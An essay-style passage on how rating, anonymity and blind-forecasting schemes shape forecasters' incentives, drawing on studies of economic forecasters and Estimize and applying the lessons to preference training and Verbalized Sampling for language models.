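Many answers have no outcome that a program can score. For these, developers can choose more knowledgeable raters, but a little expertise may not help.

Suppose raters comparing answers A and B start out 80% sure that A is right. If their own evidence is right 75% of the time, it is too weak to change their minds, so they will always choose A. If it is right 85% of the time, they will choose whichever answer it supports. A model whose independent evidence is right 90% of the time and points to B would then win about 63% of comparisons by answering B, up from none when the raters' evidence was right 75% of the time.

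Experts cost more than ordinary raters, and they may share the conventional view of their field. Giving ordinary raters time and a search engine might have some of the same effect as using experts. The raters in Sharma and colleagues' experiment could not look anything up, so repeating it with some raters allowed to search would be a useful test.

Developers could also have people rate answers after the outcome is known. Raters would then have less reason to reward an answer just because it looked plausible. But in Meloso and colleagues' laboratory game, evaluators saw the right answer and still punished some mistakes too harshly. A rater who knows that growth was 2% may prefer a forecast of 2% to one of 3%, even if the evidence at the time supported 3%. And if raters choose whichever of two forecasts came closer, the rating becomes a small forecasting contest.

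A fixed formula is therefore safer than a delayed rating when the outcome is a number or an event. Delayed ratings are more useful for advice, where someone has to judge how well things turned out, but they can't be used to test advice that stopped a project from going ahead.

### Anonymity

Economists have tried to reduce reputation's influence by hiding forecasters' names. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, publishes each forecast under a code number. Anonymity is meant to free forecasters from pressure to conform, according to a 1993 account by Croushore that Marinovic and colleagues quote. It also prevents forecasters from claiming credit for good forecasts, and some economists worry that anonymous forecasters will take less care.

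In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), Stark used that anonymous survey to check Lamont's finding that forecasters become more radical as they gain experience. Lamont had studied *Business Week*'s forecasters, whose names were public. Stark's results contradicted Lamont's, but Stark attributed this to a difference in the surveys' methods and suggested that a more general theory could explain both results. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that anonymity makes people honest.

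Anonymity may change little if forecasters have already prepared a public forecast. According to Marinovic and colleagues, industry experts say forecasters often submit the same figure to the anonymous survey. Changing it takes effort, and the survey's editor might notice the difference. Forecasts in the anonymous survey were more spread out than those in a public one, which could mean they were more exaggerated.

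Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, also found signs of exaggeration in the anonymous survey. Forecasters gave too little weight to public information, such as the previous consensus, and too much to their private information. This is consistent with wanting to stand out. The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, which stay confidential for five years, showed neither bias.

Random errors of the kind Clements described could explain some of this too. An error that makes a forecast too high also makes its latest revision too large. A regression that includes both the revision and public news could then make forecasters appear to underuse the news. The Federal Reserve comparison counts against this explanation only if the staff forecasts contain similar random errors.

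Preference training has no close equivalent of anonymity. It rewards the answer itself, so hiding the model's name from raters would leave most of the incentive in place. Developers could exempt some answers from rating, but the model might carry its habits over to them, much as forecasters give an anonymous survey the same forecasts they publish under their own names.

### Hiding other people's forecasts

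Another approach is to collect each forecast before the forecaster sees anyone else's. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this on Estimize, a website where professionals, students and others forecast company earnings. In 2015 they hid the Estimize forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks, though these users could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. They paired each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see both the Estimize forecasts and the Wall Street average.

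Individually, the blind forecasts were less accurate by about 0.2 cents per share, but their average was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, but an ordinary one-sided sign test gives about 0.02, so the evidence is weaker than their p-value suggests.

An average can improve while the individual forecasts get worse because

$$\text{squared error of the average}=\text{average squared error}-\text{variance of the forecasts}$$

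Suppose actual earnings are 3 and two people forecast 2 and 5. The average forecast is 3.5, with a squared error of 0.25. If they see each other's forecasts and move to 3.5 and 4.5, the average squared error of their individual forecasts falls from 2.5 to 1.25. But the average forecast is now 4, and its squared error rises to 1.

In a pilot study with 13 stocks, users made a blind forecast and could then revise it after seeing other users' forecasts. The blind average was more accurate than the revised average for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But its total advantage on the ten stocks and its total disadvantage on the two were almost exactly equal, at about 3.2 cents per share, so the average size of the error hardly differed.

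Estimize adopted blind forecasting in November 2015. For the same stocks, its average forecast then beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57% before the experiment. The two figures come from different years, so other changes could have contributed.

Da and Huang use "herding" to mean any reliance on others' estimates. On average, Estimize users gave their own evidence too much weight. Seeing others' forecasts partly corrected this, which helps explain why individual accuracy improved.

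For language models, the best choice depends on how people use the answers. A developer who combines several models should collect their answers separately first. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes, as the copies did in Begin and colleagues' work, so mixing model families may work better. Someone who wants one forecast from one model may do better to show it the consensus.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

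Users can recover some of a model's lost variety without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for several answers, five for example, with a probability for each. A model tends to return its most typical joke when asked for one joke about coffee, but a request for a set of jokes with probabilities tends to produce a range closer to the one the model learned from its original training text.

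In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas, when asked directly to name an American state. When it was asked for states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states appeared in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. However, the user has to read more answers, and quality falls if the prompt asks for too many at once.

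The probabilities a model gives in Verbalized Sampling may reflect how often an answer appears in text rather than how likely it is to be true. A common misconception could get a high probability because many people have repeated it. Asked for five growth forecasts, a model might list 4% as just one possibility even when its evidence favours that figure. Verbalized Sampling can bring an unconventional answer to the user's attention, but the user still has to judge whether the evidence supports it.
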